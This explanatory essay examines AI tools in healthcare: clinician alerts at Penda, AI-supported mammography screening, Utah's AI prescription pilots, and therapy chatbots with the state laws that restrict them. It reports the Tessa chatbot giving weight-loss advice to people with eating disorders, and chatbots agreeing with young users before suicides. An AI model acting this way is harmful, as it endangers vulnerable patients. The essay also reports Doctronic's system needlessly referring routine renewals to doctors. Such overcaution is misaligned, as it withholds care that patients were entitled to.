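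The Nigerian result shows that reviewers of notes can see progress that a doctor in the room does not, and both Penda studies relied on such reviewers for their evidence of better diagnosis and treatment. It doesn't show that AI Consult failed, because the Nigerian workers used a prototype without Penda's months of coaching. They also weren't treating anyone, and many of the patients had problems beyond what such workers normally handle.

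### Learning from the alerts or leaning on them

Korom and colleagues also measured how often a clinician's first attempt triggered a red alert. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with such an alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. The share also fell when treatment decisions were considered alone. This is good evidence that clinicians learned something from the alerts, though part of what they learned may have been how to write notes that avoid alerts, for example by always recording vital signs.

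The trial's researchers warn that reliance on the tool could erode clinicians' skills, but nobody has reported what happens when Penda switches it off. Doctors can do better with a tool and still end up worse without it than they were before. In a colonoscopy study described in Bloomberg's *AI Eroded Doctors' Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025), doctors' detection rate after the AI was removed was about 20% lower than before they used it. Penda could test for this cheaply by running the tool in shadow mode for a month for clinicians who now use it and counting the hidden alerts.

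So far, clinicians at Penda have ignored good advice more often than they have followed bad advice, unlike the village health workers who gradually stopped checking ASHABot's answers. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% in part, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. In Nigeria, workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A rule that the clinician always decides is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody checks how well clinicians decide.

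Penda's managers can check this because they see the alerts. Sarah Kiptinness, its head of medical services, told Park that she wants to use them to show each clinician where they are strong and where they need training. The nurse-midwives in Salumbar could not see what health workers were asking. But a clinician who knows that managers count unresolved alerts may accept a wrong one to protect a score, which would count as an improvement on Penda's measure.

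### Who paid for the human support

The language model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, which would come to $16,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, after adjustment. The researchers suggest that such tools could save money overall, but they acknowledge that they have not worked out the full cost. The 4 cents excludes spending on champions, coaching sessions and engineers. Penda has its own pharmacies, so the saving on antibiotics probably goes mostly to patients and insurers, while Penda pays for the coaching.

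Clinicians' time may be the largest cost. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. An extra 3.4 minutes on every visit would total nearly 23,000 hours a year, the work of about 11 full-time clinicians. The trial found a much smaller difference, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so it is unclear how much time the tool adds.

Outsiders paid for much of the rest. OpenAI funded the 2025 study, helped analyse it, and gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no say in its design or analysis. Penda's managers and clinicians did the coaching. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, yet reviewers still rated the notes more highly, which suggests that Penda may not need to keep up the full effort indefinitely. But the trial started straight after the coaching campaign, in a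 company that already audits its clinicians regularly, so it doesn't show what a clinic would gain from the software alone.

Korom told Park that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to work entirely without AI Consult. He also sees potential in giving such tools to people with no medical training, such as social workers, and asks, "How far can we push this?" Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI might draft clinicians' notes or deal with patients itself, so that more people get care. A social worker with the tool would be doing part of the clinical officer's job, and an AI that sees patients itself would leave the clinical officer out of those visits, so both uses would go beyond checking a clinician's work.

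## Removing a doctor's check in mammography and prescribing

Penda's software added a check to visits that mostly had none. Breast screening in Europe and prescribing in the United States already have one. Two radiologists usually read every scan, and a licensed professional must approve prescriptions. A Swedish trial replaced most second readings with AI, and companies in Utah are testing whether AI can approve prescriptions itself. Supporters describe both changes as help for doctors.

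### One scan and two radiologists

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite healthy women, so nearly all the scans are normal. Radiologists in these programmes read hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A tired reader can easily miss something, so many programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan independently and a consensus meeting may settle disagreements. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to keep this up.

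The Swedish trial tested a way to screen with fewer readings by radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

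The table combines the final results with detection rates cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI and one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

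The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, because many of them are cancers that the readers missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but this could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count an increase of up to 20% as no worse than double reading, so the AI narrowly met this standard.

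The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear before the next screening. With AI, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others may never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but a slow cancer that would never have harmed the woman could also fit that description. Fewer cancers at the next screening round would be better evidence, and the trial has not reported deaths.

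### What happened to the second reading

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the best-known figure, a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, comes from interim results from 2023. Double reading takes two readings per woman, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 readings per woman, which means roughly 88% of the women had one human reader and 12% had two. If that held for the whole trial, radiologists did about 47,000 fewer second readings.

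Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that "with the support from AI" radiologists can detect more cancers safely and efficiently. Despite the headline, the trial found fewer interval cancers. The software did support, or augment, the remaining reader by providing a risk score and marked images, but it also automated the second reader's task for most women.

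Using AI also created a little extra work in the trial. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, doctors called back 2.2% of women in the AI group for more tests and 2.0% in the other group. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, that difference means about 200 more call-backs, compared with 88,000 fewer readings.

Whether radiologists lose their jobs because of the saving depends on demand, as it did for the hundred support workers, but a screening programme cannot sell more scans by cutting the price, because the number it reads depends on how many women attend. To keep its radiologists as busy as before, the programme would have to screen 79% more women. Guidelines have recently recommended extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies. If a programme for women aged 50 to 69 added those aged 45–49 and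 70–74, it would cover a 30-year age range instead of a 20-year one, or about 50% more women, which would still not use up the saving.

The saving in reading work is less likely to reduce jobs where there are already too few readers. Lund University, where Lång works, says breast radiologists are in short supply, and ecancer reports that the researchers consider AI screening particularly justified where staff are short. A programme with a backlog can use the 44% saving to clear it without anyone losing work, while a fully staffed programme could employ fewer readers.

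Programmes could use the same kind of software without removing a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the scan went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design helps radiologists find more cancers but saves them no readings. It also keeps the two radiologists' opinions independent, which they would not fully be if the radiologists saw the AI's marks before deciding. The Swedish design costs less and has stronger evidence, but the choice between the two depends largely on staffing.

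Double reading may also help train radiologists. Two radiologists who disagree about a scan have to explain their reasoning to each other, and a junior learns when a senior overrules the call. The trial didn't measure this effect, but surgical residents lost similar mentoring when robots let surgeons operate without their help. Programmes that adopt the Swedish design could keep double reading for trainees, though they would lose some of the saving.

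### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology places, that radiologist vacancy rates were at their highest ever, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, which made radiology the country's second-highest-paid medical specialty. Their average pay was 48% higher than in 2015, or about 10% higher after inflation.

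One of several reasons Mousa gives is that radiologists do much more than interpret images. In one study, they spent 36% of their time on interpretation and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He still expected AI and radiologists to do most of that analysis together, and radiologists to become far more efficient.

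So Hinton was wrong about jobs partly because he treated one task as a radiologist's whole job. But the American figures are weak evidence about the effects of the Swedish change. American radiologists normally read screening mammograms alone, so they have no second readings to lose, and screening is only a small part of the specialty. Evidence that second readers are losing work would have to come from the staffing records of European screening programmes, which have barely begun to adopt the Swedish design.

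### Renewing a prescription without a doctor

American patients who take a drug for years need a prescriber to renew it when the refills run out. In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, under a 2024 law that lets the state suspend some rules for companies testing AI.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the system renews a prescription. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. A chatbot then asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether they have had the right laboratory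 tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. The system may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances.

Utah went further in October, when Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which AI writes a first prescription for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, then get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within 10 to 15 minutes. The service starts at $4.99 a month. It covers only mild to moderate acne, and a human doctor takes the severe cases, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Nolla's software prescribes only treatments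 applied to the skin.

Both pilots withdraw the doctor in stages.

| Doctor's role | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every side effect or escalation |

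Doctronic's first stage may last longer than the contract suggests. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so its doctors cannot move to sampling before the end of December. Nolla also needs 95% agreement with its doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval before moving to each new stage.

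These targets can catch a plainly bad system, but they can't establish that one that looks good is safe. If 500 patients pass without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, by the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of patients. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that. Agreement on 95 of the first 100 patients would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%.

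Sampling is weaker still at catching individual mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100 renewals is wrong and the AI issues 1,000 a month. A doctor who reviews 5% of them sees 50 and has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of finding no mistakes that month. At 10%, the chance is 37%. Over a year the doctor would notice the problem, but about 120 patients would have received a wrong renewal, and the doctor would have reviewed only 6 to 12 of those.

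### The argument over Utah's pilots

Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals* reproduces the launch announcement, which promised that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". But Doctronic's own proposal to the state describes a system "to perform the prescription renewal function currently performed by physicians". In the final stage, the system would do this for most patients.

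Drug Topics (2026) quotes an interviewee who says that in later phases the AI will decide independently, but a Doctronic physician "will still be listed as the prescriber". The contract protects that physician from the state's professional conduct rules for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. A pharmacist can at least tell that a renewal came from an AI system, because the proposal requires a label, and can refer doubtful renewals to a Doctronic doctor.

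There is a good case for automating renewals. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that many patients can't easily get to a doctor or afford the visit, and that pharmacists generally can't renew prescriptions. Doctors aren't paid for renewing them by email, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Those are the company's figures, but the difficulty is real. Like the ASHAs' registers, renewals are a task that few doctors would miss.

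The case for the acne pilot also rests on the scarcity of experts. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, asked in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* whether patients with melanoma want their dermatologists busy with basic acne. The argument is strong where waiting lists are long, but a dermatologist who sees a patient about acne may also notice a suspicious mole on the neck that a face scan in an app would probably miss.

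The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board wrote that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that someone who keeps refilling without this may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians said a refill request can be the moment when a doctor spots a worsening condition. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He does not object to AI prescribing as such, but wants it to meet standards like those doctors have to meet (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

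The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. That addresses the pilot as it stood in April 2026, but the board also objected to what it was designed to become. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, raised the same objection, warning that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The state has since set up a working group with the board, and Utah officials say that board members helped to develop the Nolla pilot.

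Much of the disagreement is about how doctors renew prescriptions now. The board describes a careful reassessment at each refill, while Doctronic says clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If Doctronic is right about most renewals, its chatbot usually asks more questions than a doctor does. The state could compare the two by having the same reviewers judge the AI's renewals mixed with a sample of ordinary renewals by Utah doctors, but the pilot doesn't do this.

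Doctors may also have information that the AI lacks. A chatbot without access to the patient's health record depends on the patient to remember a kidney test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the record, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended a "soft requirement", which encourages access without insisting on it.

### Five months of results

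Doctronic's doctors reviewed every case in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the results as percentages.

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought this overly cautious | 9 |

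When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. In 97% of the renewals the AI recommended, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This is a generous measure because one favourable opinion was enough. In about two requests in 100, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor would have approved as it stood.

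The doctors work for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it should have asked. The state has commissioned an independent review. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after launch, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The first reports do not cover whether patients took their medicines more regularly, which is the reason for the pilot.

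By August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Human involvement could shrink even without a change of phase if the system were made less cautious in cases like the nine in 100 where it was overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, while the state's data sheet said it was not rushing to reduce the caution. Both companies also want to widen what they prescribe. Pavelle hopes to add drugs such as GLP-1s, and Fadul sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu. Michelle Mello calls this risk "scope creep", since a system approved for one use may face less scrutiny for the next.

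Oskowitz expects AI to take over many routine tasks, such as ordering tests and analysing the results, so that doctors can manage thousands more patients. In a state short of doctors, that could mean more care. No one else involved has said as clearly that each patient would need much less of a doctor's labour.

### Does the remaining check still work?

All these designs rely on a person who still looks at some of the cases. Even after months of seeing mostly correct answers, that person must be able to spot an error and willing to say so.

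The most direct evidence on ability comes from the Polish colonoscopy study that raised the question for Penda. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight them on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

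The researchers suspect that the doctors became less attentive when nothing on the screen prompted them. But the study was observational, and the doctors may also have been rushed, because the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, 74% more than before. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since trials generally find that such tools raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall, although the analysis adjusted for age and sex. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures, so lapsed attention is a more likely explanation than lost knowledge.

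In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so it shows how strongly a suggestion influences radiologists, but not how often patients would be harmed as a result.

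The Swedish trial is reassuring about overreliance, because a single reader with AI did at least about as well as two readers over 20 months of real screening. Radiologists who relied too heavily on the software would have let more interval cancers through. Nobody has published a comparison of how well those radiologists read without AI before and after the trial, so the software's accuracy could still be hiding a gradual loss of skill. That loss would matter if the software failed or a new scanner made its scores unreliable.

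Programmes can test whether their human reviewers notice errors. Airport security systems regularly insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, and supervisors count how many the staff catch. A screening programme could do the same with old scans of known cancers that the software had given a low score. Doctronic could add invented patients to its doctors' review queue, such as one with a recommendation to renew a medicine that interacts badly with a newer one. If the doctors approved those renewals as well, their 91% agreement with the AI would be very weak evidence that its recommendations were sound.

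## Therapy chatbots and the limits of automated care

Utah lets software renew antidepressant prescriptions, but other American states do not let software provide the therapy that often accompanies them. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts seven such states as of November. Critics of AI prescribing mostly worry that the software will miss something, while critics of AI therapy often argue that technology cannot replace human care at all, because talking to another person is part of the treatment.

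### What a therapist provides

A therapist finds the right words, recognises a crisis, is accountable for what happens to the patient, and is a person who cares about them. The claim that technology can't replace human care might refer to any of these, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's replies are as good as a therapist's by having judges compare them or by following patients' symptoms. They can also study a chatbot's judgement in a crisis, but this is much harder because crises are rare and it would be unethical to leave suicidal people alone with an untested chatbot.

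Responsibility for a patient's care is mostly a matter of law. Dominic Candido, a psychologist for 35 years, told Valley News (2026) that he has a fiduciary duty to act in his patients' best interests and that an app doesn't. Improving the model would not create such a duty, but a legislature could make a company or a supervising clinician legally responsible for the app's care. Researchers could then measure whether this makes patients safer.

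A chatbot that feels nothing can't care about anyone, whatever a trial finds, but trials can show whether patients need a person who cares in order to get better, and whether they prefer one. The ASHABot study made a claim of this kind about the emotional support that nurse-midwives give village health workers, but did not measure that support.

### How Tessa replaced a helpline

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, ran a telephone helpline with a few full-time employees and many volunteers, according to Gizmodo. In 2023, after the employees voted to unionise, NEDA announced that it would close the helpline and offer a chatbot called Tessa, as CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports. Former staff alleged that NEDA had fired them in retaliation. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers sometimes automate to weaken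 a union. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove NEDA's motive.

Michigan Public (2023) reports that researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, a narrower job than answering people who already have one. AI features added later led it to give weight-loss advice. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who tried Tessa after hearing about the closure, said it soon told her how to lose weight "safely and sustainably". AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* reports that Tessa told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and to measure their body fat with calipers. When Gizmodo's reporters typed "I hate my body", Tessa could not respond properly.

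*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took its chatbot offline less than a week after announcing that the bot, Tessa, would replace its helpline. The helpline was still due to close on 1 June, which would leave callers with neither service.

Much of what Tessa said was ordinary dieting advice, which might have seemed fine to a judge who did not know who was asking. Helpline staff know that nearly everyone who contacts them has an eating disorder or fears one, and a good reply has to take that into account. The case is weak evidence about what today's much better models would say. Since Maxwell found the fault in one conversation, it is stronger evidence against closing a service before testing its replacement, a mistake the Commonwealth Bank of Australia also made.

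### Two trials, with and without a person in between

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, tested HAILEY, an AI tool that suggests wording to volunteers on TalkLife, an online platform where people with mental health problems support one another. Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, talks to patients directly. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published its first randomised trial in March 2025.

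| | HAILEY | Therabot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 peer supporters | 210 adults with symptoms |
| Comparison group | Supporters without suggestions | People on a waiting list |
| Length | About 20 minutes | 8 weeks |
| Outcome | Empathy of written replies | Patients' symptoms |
| Human check | Supporter decides on every suggestion | Staff read replies after patients received them |

Suppose someone writes that their job is getting more stressful every day, and a supporter starts to reply, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding a question about whether the person has talked to their boss. The supporter can accept, edit or ignore these suggestions.

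Both groups had brief training in empathy and then answered ten old TalkLife posts each. On an automated empathy scale from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without, a difference of 19.6%. Other TalkLife users found the assisted replies more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37% of the time. Supporters who reported difficulty writing replies scored 1.74 with the tool, against 1.25 for similar people without it. This almost closed the gap with the other supporters, much as the customer support assistant did for novices. But supporters were asked about difficulty after the task, so the tool may have affected who reported it.

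The replies originally posted on TalkLife averaged only 1.11, so supporters without AI already scored 0.37 points higher, a larger gap than the 0.29 points HAILEY added. The training may account for this, or the study may have attracted people who care more about helping. If the training was responsible, a short lesson may do as much as the software, although Sharma and colleagues point out that the effects of training tend to fade.

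HAILEY's trial provides no evidence about crises, because the researchers filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm and recommended passing them to therapists. At least one got through because it had spaces between the letters of "cut". The researchers also did not ask the people who wrote the posts whether the replies helped them.

### What Therabot did for its users

Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the laboratory behind Therabot, described its training to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in slides titled *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*. An early version trained on peer-support forums learned to echo users' depressive talk. Another, trained on transcripts of real therapy, picked up therapists' bad habits, and experts judged fewer than 15% of its replies appropriate. The team then had clinicians write example conversations, which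 raised the figure to over 85%. Real therapists' work is thus a lower standard than one might expect, and the chatbot depends on a great deal of expert labour.

The trial used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers put 104 of them on a waiting list and gave the other 106 access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on the app.

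Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot. This figure overstates Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives the changes on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, a difference of 3.5 points. More than 40% of the users' improvement might therefore have happened anyway. A fall of five points is usually considered meaningful to a patient.

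Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between groups by the typical spread between people, and call 0.8 large. Jacobson reports 0.90 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. Dividing the 3.5 points by the spread in individual changes gives only about 0.6, presumably because the team standardised its figure differently. Either number is a substantial effect for an app. Earlier chatbots had smaller effects. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review, reports pooled effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety across 18 trials, though most of those trials compared the chatbot with something other than a waiting list, such as a self-help book.

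The trial's main weakness is that its control group was a waiting list. Participants knew whether they were getting help, and people who hope to feel better often report that they do. Dartmouth's comparison with outpatient therapy relies on other studies, because nobody saw a therapist as part of this trial. The eating disorder result has little bearing on the work of NEDA's helpline. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that participants in that group were at risk and did not have an established disorder.

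### Who was watching Therabot

Staff read all of Therabot's replies, but only after users had received them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, for instance when Therabot had given medical advice. These 28 interventions were rare relative to the roughly 26,000 messages users sent, but they amounted to about one for every four users. If these rates held for 100,000 users, staff would have to respond to about 14,000 safety concerns and read the replies to some 25 million messages in eight weeks.

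The trial therefore tested a chatbot monitored by a clinical team. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study with Jacobson, said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously in mental health". When Therabot detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button that calls the emergency services or a crisis line. Without monitoring, no staff would notice if the user didn't press it.

Critics have good reason to worry about how therapy chatbots handle crises. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) reports that several young people have died by suicide after using chatbots, and that these systems tend to agree with their users. Such cases can't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse or better, because conversations that prevent a suicide don't make the news. Companies could publish how often their systems detect suicidal users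 and what happens next.

By August 2026 Therabot was still available only in research studies. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring Therabot to market, so they now have a financial interest in the results.

### Does it matter who wrote the reply?

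Several experiments have separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who readers think wrote it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, people rated answers to questions from an online forum, some written by doctors and some by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers who had really written each answer and misled others. Readers found ChatGPT's answers more empathic regardless of who they thought had written them, but they also found any answer more empathic if they believed a doctor had written it. ChatGPT's answers received the highest ratings when they were attributed to a doctor.

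*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a similar experiment on whether people felt heard. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they thought AI had written the reply. When the replies were labelled honestly, people felt equally heard by both. People seem to value both the right words and the belief that somebody meant them, and a company could exploit this by hiding its use of AI.

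Ratings of a single message may not predict what people want or what helps them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people don't always choose the empathy they rate higher. A patient might reasonably choose a clumsy reply from a person over a better one from software because the person gave up time to write it.

The best test so far of whether the label affects treatment is a Swedish trial by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. It enrolled 263 adults to test a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test and change anxious thoughts and habits. Some participants received feedback about once a week, written by either a human or a language model. The researchers misled half of this group about which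 had written it, after participants had agreed that they might be deceived. Other participants took the course without feedback or waited.

Before treatment, participants expected feedback from a person to be more credible. Yet neither who wrote the feedback nor who they were told wrote it had a detectable effect on their symptoms or their therapeutic alliance, the trust and cooperation between patient and therapist. This is evidence that patients can improve without believing that a person is helping them.

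The study comparing AI and human feedback isn't conclusive, because the researchers stopped recruiting early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480. On a 68-point anxiety scale, the plausible difference between the two ranged from about four points in one direction to six in the other. That range is too wide to show that AI was no worse by the researchers' own standard of 3.3 points. Ten of the 13 human therapists were students. The course itself may also have accounted for most of the improvement, and a weekly note on homework is a small part of what a therapist does.

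A licensed psychologist also reviewed every AI message before it went out and changed none of them. The messages may have needed no changes, but it is unclear whether the reviewer would have caught a bad one, a question that Utah's prescribing pilots also left open.

### What Illinois bars and permits

Illinois has written the complement framing into law for one profession. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer the public therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI do any of four things:

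- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes offering empathy or reassurance
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, session notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. If they record or transcribe a session, the client must first agree in writing to the use of AI. Therapists remain fully responsible for whatever the system produces. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

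These rules let AI do the paperwork but reserve the conversation for a person. That suits a profession with full caseloads, since therapists can spend the time they save on notes with patients. But the distinction has odd results. The act exempts peer support, so TalkLife volunteers in Illinois could probably use a tool like HAILEY. A licensed therapist who used the same tool with a client might break the law, because it responds to the client's distress and helps write a therapeutic message. The Swedish arrangement, in which a psychologist approves AI drafts, might also be illegal in Illinois for the same reason, even though a professional makes the final decision.

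Five more states passed laws in 2026. The table draws on the Colorado and Vermont acts, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and, for Maine, the law firm Orrick's tracker.

| State | Enacted | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | April | Nobody may present AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | April | Much as in Illinois, but approved research is exempt |
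| Colorado | June | AI may communicate therapeutically only while the professional takes part live |
| Vermont | June | A professional must provide the service, and must review and approve any AI contribution |
| Rhode Island | June | Much as in Illinois |

Since July 2025, Nevada, the seventh state on Ruder's list, has barred AI systems from posing as therapists or being designed to do a therapist's work, according to an app maker's survey, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). Tennessee's place on the list is doubtful because its rule covers only what companies claim. Utah and Nebraska allow mental health chatbots with conditions. Utah requires them to disclose that they are not human and forbids companies to sell what users type. Nebraska requires disclosure and bars chatbots from presenting themselves as professional care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska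 and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Disclosure also rules out presenting a chatbot under a doctor's name, the arrangement that readers rated highest in the labelling experiment.

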